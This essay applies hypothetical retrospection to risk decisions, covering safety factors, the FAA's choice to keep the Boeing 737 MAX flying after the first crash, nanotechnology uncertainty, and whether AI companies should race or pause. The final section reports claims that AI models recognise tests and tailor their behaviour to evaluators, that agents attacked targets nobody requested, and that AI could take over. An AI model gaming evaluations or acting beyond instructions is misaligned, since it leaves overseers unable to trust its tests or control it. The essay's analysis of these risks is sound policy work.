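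The team does not appear to have published a newer version since May 2025. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) still lists the representation of uncertainty in these systems' ethical reasoning as an open question, and gives the example of drones that may disturb the wildlife they monitor. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that machine ethics typically combines values and uncertainties into an overall judgment. The planner also does this, by adding up probabilities of failure across theories.

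The researchers see a practical advantage in the arguments because an inquiry could reproduce them after something went wrong. If Hal died waiting, an inquiry could see from them that the planner had put Carla first. It would still have to ask the people who chose that ranking to defend it. The researchers also expect people to find such arguments natural, but neither paper tests this.

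## Applying the method to engineering design and new technology

Engineers and safety managers regularly have to consider rare accidents, and few of them could search through every branch before each decision. They can use Hansson's short version of the method, which is to make a decision that they can defend even if an accident happens. Many severe accidents come from careless acts that look indefensible afterwards, and a manager who imagines the accident first has a chance to avoid such acts. Hansson thinks this rule arguably gives risk managers more useful guidance than many cost-benefit analyses.

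The rule leaves out every branch without an accident. This is often harmless, because managers already see the cost of precautions in the monthly accounts. But for an expensive precaution such as sprinklers, the manager needs the full method.

### Safety factors

Engineers used safety margins long before they could calculate the probability of an accident. A *safety factor* is the load a component can bear divided by the largest load engineers expect it to carry. A beam that can hold 20 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 10 has a safety factor of 2.

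A safety margin helps protect against mistakes in the design assumptions, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers expect a load of 10 tonnes, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. If they are right, a beam that can hold 15 tonnes has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of failing, and paying for one that can hold 20 seems pointless. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone misread the plans and the expected load is really 16 tonnes. The weaker beam would probably collapse under that load, so its overall chance of failure is about 1 in 1,200, compared with about 1 in 30 million for the stronger beam.

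Almost all the benefit of the extra steel is protection against a mistake that the first calculation ignored. An engineer who designs for double the expected load can defend that choice without knowing how likely such a mistake was.

A safety factor protects only against too great a load, so a beam twice as strong as necessary can still rust through. Engineers therefore also remove hazards, for example by replacing a flammable solvent, and add further barriers in case one fails for an unforeseen reason. A chemical plant that handles poisonous hydrogen sulphide may rely on sound construction, regular valve inspections, a gas alarm with an evacuation plan, and a trained rescue team.

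### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so new software called MCAS had pushed it down. In early November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on a redesign. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March (*Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, FAA, 2022).

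On 3 December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA completed an estimate of how many more 737 MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing never fixed the software. It estimated more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years, and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if the software misfired. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. These figures appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the committee's Democratic staff, who took them from an FAA document and briefing.

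In December, the FAA expected a fix within eight months, so it was accepting the risk of a crash during that period, not the risk of 15 crashes over 30 years. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, that makes 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one in every 9,600. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019, and that many aircraft fly for 258 aircraft-years in eight months. The chance of another crash before the fix was therefore roughly 258 / 9,600, or 3%. At about 193 deaths per crash, the expected loss was about five lives.

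Another FAA estimate gives a similar result. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the FAA put the risk between the crashes at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. If each aircraft flew ten hours a day, that comes to two or three deaths across the fleet in eight months.

The FAA's figures can also be used to estimate how often crews would face the problem. If only one crew in 100 fails to handle it, 15 crashes imply 1,500 emergencies, or one in every 96 aircraft-years. The FAA should therefore have expected the software to misfire two or three times before the fix, and each time the passengers' survival would have depended on the crew. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumption about pilots.

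| Share of crews that fail | Chance of another crash before the fix | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 24% | 52 |
| 25% | 49% | 130 |

### The options in December 2018

The FAA could rely on the directive alone and leave the aircraft flying, as it did, or ground the fleet until Boeing had fixed the software. Imagining a second crash suggests a third option, testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator without warning them what would go wrong. After such a crash, the victims' families would ask how the FAA knew that 99 out of 100 crews would cope, and the FAA could have used the test to find out.

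| Option | Branch in which it is hardest to defend |
|---|---|
| Keep flying with the directive alone | The same fault causes another crash before the fix |
| Ground the fleet | The fix takes far longer than expected, and tests show that nearly every crew would have coped |
| Keep flying while testing crews at once | A crash happens during the tests |

In the branch where grounding is hardest to defend, airlines have lost a great deal of money and passengers have had flights cancelled. Some travellers may have driven instead and died on the road, as happened after the Hatfield derailment. But the 387 grounded aircraft were a small share of the world's airliners, so most passengers could have flown on another.

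### What the FAA and Boeing knew

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made its decision. The committee reports that he later confirmed in writing that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and the software's response. The FAA also said that it had decided to require a redesign when it issued the directive, before it finished the risk analysis (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). So the FAA knew in December 2018 that the aircraft had a dangerous defect.

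The FAA had much less evidence that pilots could handle the defect. One aircraft had already crashed, although the fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 in 17 months. If deliveries were steady, that is about 170 aircraft-years. At a rate of one crash in every 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early would have been about 2%. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky or crews had been failing much more often than 1 in 100. In the second case, the FAA was relying on its directive to reduce the failure rate enormously. FlightGlobal notes that the directive did not mention MCAS, though pilots learned about the software in November.

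On 17 December, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation that should have increased the agency's doubts. Boeing's safety assessment had not analysed false readings from a single sensor, and had treated repeated misfires of the software as no worse than one misfire. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA agreed early the next year.

Boeing also had evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA or the airlines. Anyone making a fair retrospection must therefore judge Boeing more severely than the FAA.

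It is not always clear what an organisation knows. The 737 MAX's chief engineer told the committee that he had not heard of the simulator result until 2020, and the FAA's top safety official said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. A manager whom nobody told may be personally blameless, but Boeing could hardly defend itself by saying its engineers did not pass on test results, because it decided how they reported them.

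The FAA could have asked Boeing for such results. *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, in The Columbian, reports that the agency began asking detailed questions about the software in early January 2019. The FAA could also have run its own test, which would have cost little compared with the loss of an aircraft.

### A verdict without the second crash

Anyone judging the FAA today knows that an aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, and hindsight bias will make that crash seem more predictable than it was. The case is also famous because it ended badly. Regulators often let aircraft keep flying while a manufacturer corrects a fault, and few people hear about it if nothing happens. A fair verdict should therefore be the same as if Boeing had delivered the fix in July 2019 without another crash.

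An FAA spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. If the 1% figure was right, there was a 97% chance that nothing would happen before the fix.

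But the assumption about pilots was not conservative, and it lacked the safety margin that engineers build into a beam. Keeping the aircraft in service without testing that assumption seems indefensible given what the FAA knew by mid-December. It knew about the defect and that the passengers' safety depended on the crews, and it could have checked the crews' performance within weeks. Nobody had told the passengers about the estimate, so they could not use it to choose another aircraft. All this would still be true if the fix had arrived in time.

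Grounding the fleet meets the main rule. The airlines could complain about the cost, but the FAA could answer that the aircraft had a defect that had probably just killed 189 people. Testing crews while the aircraft flew is harder to judge. Over three weeks, the chance of a crash would have been about 0.2% if 1% of crews failed, but about 6% if 25% did. Someone could reasonably defend that risk for a short time, though grounding the aircraft during the tests would have been safer.

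The second crash is evidence about how often crews would fail. Suppose the FAA had been 90% confident that 1% of crews would fail and had thought there was a 10% chance that 25% would. A crash by 10 March would raise that 10% to about 70%. That evidence was an excellent reason to ground the aircraft in March, but we can't use it to condemn the decision in December.

The verdict also depends on the reasons the FAA has made public. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes key safety decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the December analysis when a National Academies panel reviewed the agency's risk method in 2022. If the agency did have evidence that crews could cope,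 the verdict might change.

### Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

A cost-benefit analyst would compare the cost of grounding the aircraft with the value of the lives it would be expected to save. Suppose each grounded aircraft costs $300,000 a month and each life is worth $10 million. Grounding 387 aircraft for eight months then costs about $930 million. It saves about five lives, worth $52 million, if 1% of crews fail, and 130 lives, worth $1.3 billion, if 25% fail. The analyst would therefore recommend that the FAA ground the aircraft only if more than about 18% of crews fail.

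A good analyst would recommend the simulator test, because it costs very little and its result could change the decision. The two methods agree on this, but they could still disagree after the test. If it showed that 5% of crews failed, there would be a 13% chance of another crash, and the analyst would let the aircraft fly because grounding it would cost more than the value placed on the lives it could be expected to save. If the aircraft then crashed, the FAA would find it very hard to explain that decision to the families of people who had boarded without knowing of the danger and would have received little of the money saved.

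The precautionary principle has many versions. Under a strong version, anyone who wants to continue a possibly dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. The FAA would then have grounded the aircraft soon after the first crash and kept it grounded until Boeing proved that the fix worked. Under a weak version, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective precautions. This would permit grounding, but the FAA would still need something like a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether grounding was cost-effective.

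Hypothetical retrospection leads to nearly the same answer as the strong version here, because passengers had good alternatives to the 737 MAX. The two answers would differ if the grounded aircraft were the only air ambulances in a remote region. The chooser would then have to imagine justifying the grounding to patients who died waiting for a flight, while someone applying the strong version might consider only the danger of flying.

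### Technologies whose effects nobody can predict

People deciding about a technology that does not exist yet lack the evidence the FAA had, which included an aircraft, a known fault and a record of flights. In 1879, a British Post Office official told the House of Commons that few people in Britain would use the telephone, because the country had plenty of boys to carry messages. He thought of the telephone as a better telegraph, and nobody yet had the habit of chatting on it.

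In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) discusses nanotechnology, which works with structures about the size of molecules. Critics warned of devices that could control people's minds, or of self-replicating systems that might replace humanity. Enthusiasts hoped for cures for cancer and even the revival of frozen bodies. Nobody knew whether engineers could achieve any of this, so nobody could calculate meaningful probabilities. Hansson calls this *great uncertainty*, a situation in which people may not know their options, the possible consequences, which experts to trust or how to value the results.

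Debates like this consist largely of mere possibility arguments, which give no reason to think the outcome they describe is likely. In the negative form, someone argues that because A can lead to B, and B should not happen, nobody should do A. In the positive form, B is good, and the conclusion is that people should do A.

An argument from a mere possibility can be a good one. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has reason to think it is, but he should put the pistol down, because he would lose nothing by doing so.

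Most choices are harder because there are possibilities on both sides. A new drug carrier might prove toxic after many years of use, but it might also save patients whom existing treatments cannot help. People can think up such possibilities for almost any action, and Hansson warns against considering only those that somebody has happened to raise, or selecting those that support the view one already holds.

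### The five steps

In 2011, Hansson proposed a procedure for dealing with these arguments:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests.
4. Assess how serious the remaining arguments are.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

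The search for possible benefits and harms comes first because campaigners may have raised only one or the other. A government considering drug-carrying particles, for example, would ask toxicologists what could go wrong and patients what they could gain.

Scientific evidence can then give a bare possibility more weight. Researchers have shown that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, so a smoker can't reasonably dismiss the warning that cigarettes can kill by replying that newspapers say the same about eggs. Evidence can also rule out a possibility. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), notes that particles from space with at least as much energy strike the planet constantly.

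### Could the opposite happen?

In the *test of alternative effects*, one asks whether the same technology could equally well have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. If it could, the original argument fails. For this, it is enough that nobody can tell which of the two effects is more plausible.

Hansson applies this test to the fear that nanotechnology will produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. Similar implants could help disabled people regain movement and feeling. He also considers the argument that armies might use insect-sized flying robots for attacks. The robots could equally be used to gather intelligence, which could help keep the peace if countries that know more about each other are less likely to go to war. A critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender might reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists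 to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open because his point is that the test makes people examine their assumptions.

The test works best when the good and bad effects cannot be separated. With brain implants they may be separable, because a government could allow doctors to restore movement while banning any use that controls behaviour. It then has options besides developing the technology or abandoning it, and the medical benefit is no reason to ignore the danger. The benefit and the harm could also fall on different people. A prisoner controlled by an implant could fairly reject the answer that a similar device had helped a patient to walk, since Hansson denies that one person's gain automatically cancels another's loss.

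### Could it happen anyway?

The *test of alternative causes* is to ask whether the effect could just as easily come about without the technology. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson replies that the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and that any useful new technology could produce another. The fear is therefore no special reason to reject nanotechnology.

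The same test applies to hoped-for benefits. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater. But without at least an outline of how nanotechnology would do this, biotechnology or something else might be just as likely to provide the solution. The hope is a reason to fund research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular.

The nano divide shows a limit of this test. If every new technology widens inequality a little, the defenders of each one can say that the others do the same, and nobody addresses the combined effect. The nano divide fails as an objection to nanotechnology in particular, but it may still be a good reason for a policy on access to all new technologies.

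The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism fails both tests as well as the scientific one. Hansson explains that studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. It is still merely possible that the vaccine causes autism, but it is possible in the same sense that riding a merry-go-round causes autism or that the vaccine protects against autism.

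### Signs that a possibility is serious

Some possibilities remain after the tests, although nobody can say how likely they are. Hansson suggests three signs that such a possibility deserves attention: the technology is new, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that is in balance.

Novelty matters because experience is a poor guide to something new. If effects can spread without limit, people may be unable to stop them after discovering the harm. Complex systems such as the climate or an ecosystem can react in ways nobody foresaw.

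Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had all three signs. They were new compounds, they spread around the world and lasted for decades, and they entered the atmosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. Someone using these signs could have worried about the gases without knowing any ozone chemistry. A programme to monitor where the gases went would have been easy to defend, though it would be hindsight to say that the first manufacturers should have predicted the damage.

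A drug-carrying particle is also new, but it affects mainly the patients who receive it, and doctors can stop using it. A self-replicating system released into the environment would have all three signs. If both possibilities remained after the earlier steps, the self-replicating system would justify much stronger precautions, even though nobody could estimate the probability of either.

### Looking back without probabilities

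Hypothetical retrospection comes last because the earlier steps shorten the list of futures to imagine. Suppose a health ministry has reached this step with the drug carrier. Banning the research would be hardest to defend to patients whom the treatment would have cured. Approving general use after a short trial would be hardest to defend if thousands of people fell ill twenty years later. The ministry could instead start with patients who have no other good treatment, keep a register of their health, and widen access as evidence builds up.

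Under this third option, some early patients may still be harmed, and others may die while waiting for wider access. In the first case, the ministry could defend its decision by saying that the patients knew about the uncertainty and had few alternatives. In the second, it could say that it widened access as fast as the evidence allowed, but only if it actually reviews the evidence. It could give both answers without having estimated the probability of long-term harm.

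Precautions often outlast the reasons for them. In July 1974, researchers voluntarily postponed certain experiments with modified DNA. Participants at a conference in February 1975 decided that the dangers were manageable, and researchers resumed work with agreed safeguards. Hansson thinks strong evidence supported both lifting the pause and later using the technology, yet activists and some ethicists still treat genetic modification as a new technology with unknown effects. In another of his examples, many countries in the early 1980s banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to prevent the spread of HIV. Better testing later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote in 2020.

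A decision-maker can ask in which future a precaution would be hardest to defend. Often it is one where the danger has turned out to be small but nobody has reconsidered the precaution. Setting a review date and stating in advance what evidence would end the precaution make that future less likely.

Ethicists can also spend too much time on remote possibilities. Hansson complains that they have written at length about mind reading and remote control of the brain, but have given less attention to the personality changes that real brain implants might cause. Defenders of speculation reply that people once thought aeroplanes and home computers impossible, and that even a slight chance of a disaster deserves study. These are good reasons to include remote possibilities in the first step, but not to keep them on the list after they have failed the later steps.

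### How much people have used the method

Hypothetical retrospection has very little documented use in real decisions. The published applications are mostly worked examples by philosophers, including Hansson's on nuclear waste, and computer programs for invented cases. No regulator or company appears to have published an account of using the whole method to make a decision, and there seems to be no published evaluation of its use in engineering courses.

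Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, describe related ways to analyse the arguments for a policy when probabilities are missing. Their edited book on the subject includes case studies on flood risk, the clean-up of a nuclear waste site, climate engineering and synthetic biology. These studies show that people can analyse such arguments in realistic cases, but they are not evidence that any government has used hypothetical retrospection to make a decision.

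In *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, Brey (2017) writes that the study of ethical methods for new technologies is in many ways still in its infancy and that its main problem is uncertainty.

Engineers may well follow the risk manager's rule without having heard of Hansson, since at many safety meetings someone probably asks how the team would explain an accident. A regulator who wanted to try the full method could start with decisions like the FAA's in December 2018. The agency already had a written risk analysis, a review board and an expected date for the fix, so the board would only have needed to imagine the conversation with the families and record its answers.

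## Applying the method to racing or pausing AI development

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have to decide how fast to move towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. They have much less evidence than the FAA had about the 737 MAX, and their mistakes could harm everyone alive. Nobody appears to have published an application of hypothetical retrospection to this choice. Kolker and colleagues use the method for decisions that machines make, not for decisions about whether to build them. The verdicts below are therefore not Hansson's, and people with other moral views may reach different ones.

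### The chooser and the options

Suppose the chooser is a leading American company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It has four options:

- race on, improving its models as fast as it can
- continue, but train, use and release only models that meet strict safety conditions
- pause work on more capable models alone
- pause jointly with its rivals, while inspectors check that everyone complies.

A company cannot bring about a joint pause by itself, but it can offer to join one and ask governments to arrange it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. A government can bind companies in its own country, but it cannot impose a pause on foreign rivals by itself. So a company that says it favours a joint pause must still defend what it does in the meantime.

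### What choosers know in December 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the labs carried on. None of the signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) had been confident that a pause was realistic. In October 2025, the institute called in a second statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

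Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that progress should slow. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (*recursive self-improvement*), and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He published his essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

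The most prominent warning since then came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

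Others disagree. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR's assessment is compatible with Christiano's warning, which concerns models that companies have yet to build.

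### Racing on

Racing is hardest to defend in a future where the company's AI has escaped human control. Christiano describes a world in which AI systems make the decisions, nobody could stop them, and many people would probably die.

The company could say that somebody worse would otherwise have got there first. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others argued that a slowdown lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. The writer Scott Alexander defends a more careful version of this argument. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it as a plan for the companies most concerned about safety to build up a lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but doubts that one will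 happen. Buterin replies that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as plain racing.

A race can make even cautious companies take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in capability and each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their AI would be safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

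Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore overtake if s > Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead raises this to 60%, which supports Alexander's plan, but halving the enmity has the same effect. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, as can teams' knowledge about each other.

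The argument about worse rivals also assumes that the company's own AI would be safer than theirs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assumes that it hardly matters whether China or the United States wins, because the winner's AI will probably be misaligned and so pursue goals its makers did not intend. Christiano argues that if the labs keep racing with their current security, China could steal the resulting AI. If that happened, a company that had neglected its security would struggle to defend its decision afterwards by saying that it had raced to stay ahead of China.

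### Continuing under conditions

Anthropic's stated policy is closest to the second option. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make the risk very small if they build carefully.

This option is hardest to defend if a model meets every condition and then escapes control. The company would point to the tests, so its defence depends on how much it knew about their weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and passes all safe ones. A model that passes then has a

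(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, the chance is 8.2%, and passing has told the company very little.

The lower figure may be more realistic for advanced models. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. In October METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk in Anthropic's models.

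Strict conditions can delay a model. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Conditions on release are not enough, because a model can do harm during testing or internal use. Anthropic has therefore announced a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time. After a disaster, the company would have to explain why it had thought two weeks was long enough to find a fault the model might be hiding.

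### Pausing alone

A company's decision to pause alone is hardest to defend if a less careful rival takes the lead and loses control of its AI. People could then complain that the company had given up its influence when it mattered most.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the burden of proof lies with anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") is Alexander's name for a view he rejects, that companies must stop whether or not they expect their rivals to follow.

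Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a weaker proposal in which a company announces that it has stopped work on capabilities, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. He thinks this is easier for a company than promising to pause if others do, because keeping such a promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals' intentions.

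How long the company could wait depends on its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That result largely follows from the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A company would need evidence about its actual rivals, and would have to resume before the lead was gone.

No leading company appears to have a policy of pausing alone until it has solved the safety problem. In June 2026 Anthropic said that having the option of a pause would be good for the world, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Anthropic warned that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).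 In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic does accept short delays on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Six weeks is about a ninth of the time available in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If Anthropic has a lead of several months, it would struggle to argue after a disaster that it could spare only six weeks.

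### Pausing jointly

A joint pause removes the complaint about reckless rivals if everyone complies. It is hardest to defend in retrospect if it collapses or leaves a few governments and companies in permanent control.

If a pause agreement collapsed, the outcome could be worse than with no pause, because companies could use all the chips that had piled up at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that this could lead to very fast progress. In the paper's own scenario, however, a 12-month pause at the start reduces risk. It adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the pause and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, because growing computing power lets the lab get through the later, more dangerous stages sooner. On the usual definition of cumulative hazard, that would raise a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 71%. A pause that starts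 after month 12.8 raises the risk. The result assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous, which may be too optimistic.

This matters for Alexander's plan, which puts the pause at the last moment. Christiano would have the labs stop earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano's view that they should stop work on better algorithms "right now", because if a company builds a very powerful system and then holds it back, someone may steal it.

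The complaint about entrenched power would come from everyone outside the agreement, and from those who joined it while behind. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would not sacrifice the American lead, which China might reasonably see as a reason to refuse. Some critics fear that enforcing a lasting ban would require something like a worldwide police state. Others distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and argues that the industry should not police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering only days before its June call. A joint pause is easier to defend if independent inspectors run the checks, countries outside it have a say, and it ends unless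 its members renew it.

Whether governments will agree to a pause is uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested states and finds that a mutual pause is more likely to be stable when winning the race brings a smaller advantage and when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Results such as the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably reduce that doubt and so make a pause harder to agree on.

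The United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of this amounts to a pause, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But a government that never proposed a verified pause could not defend itself by saying the other side would have refused.

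### People who die waiting

Supporters of either kind of pause have to defend it to people who die of diseases that AI would have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He replies to people who say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). To take an invented example, if someone has 40 years left to live and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96%.

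That calculation compares having superintelligence soon with never having it. A pause only delays it, so the benefit of pausing should be compared with the deaths during the delay. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's pause would save more lives on average than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom allows for this, concluding that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly and then pause briefly.

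A pause on new models would also do less harm than that calculation implies, because doctors and scientists could keep using the existing ones. New drugs need trials whether or not there is a pause. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a large trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

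People's interests conflict in ways the averages don't show. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within the year gains from a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by nearly 6 percentage points, while for a 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying, 0.1 points is enough. So the old and the sick have the strongest complaint against a pause. The surgery comparison does not fully answer young people's complaint against a race, because surgeons need their patients' consent, and nobody has asked for the consent of the people a race would endanger.

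In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. He said in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, unless waiting means never building superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

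Writers disagree about whether a pause would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to abandon something so valuable for an extremely long time. Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause of a year or two, since the models and the knowledge would still exist, but a pause with no end date is harder to defend to patients.

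### Applying the two rules

The table assumes a company that takes Christiano's 10% seriously without being sure of it.

| Option | Defence in its hardest branch | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Race on | A worse rival would have won | No, unless the company had good evidence that its own AI would be much safer |
| Continue under conditions | The model passed the tests | Only if the company had good reason to trust the tests and checked internal use too |
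| Pause alone, whatever rivals do | Somebody had to stop first | Doubtful if the company expected a reckless rival to take over |
| Pause alone, resume if nobody follows | The company kept enough of its lead to resume | Probably, if it really had a lead |
| Offer a joint pause | It was the only way to slow everyone | Yes for the offer, but the company still needs another option until rivals accept |

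Given these judgments, the company may be able to satisfy the main rule by pausing alone, conditionally, and offering to make the pause joint. Strict conditions might also satisfy it, but not if the tests are as weak as METR and Christiano suggest. For governments acting together, a verified pause with a review date seems defensible.

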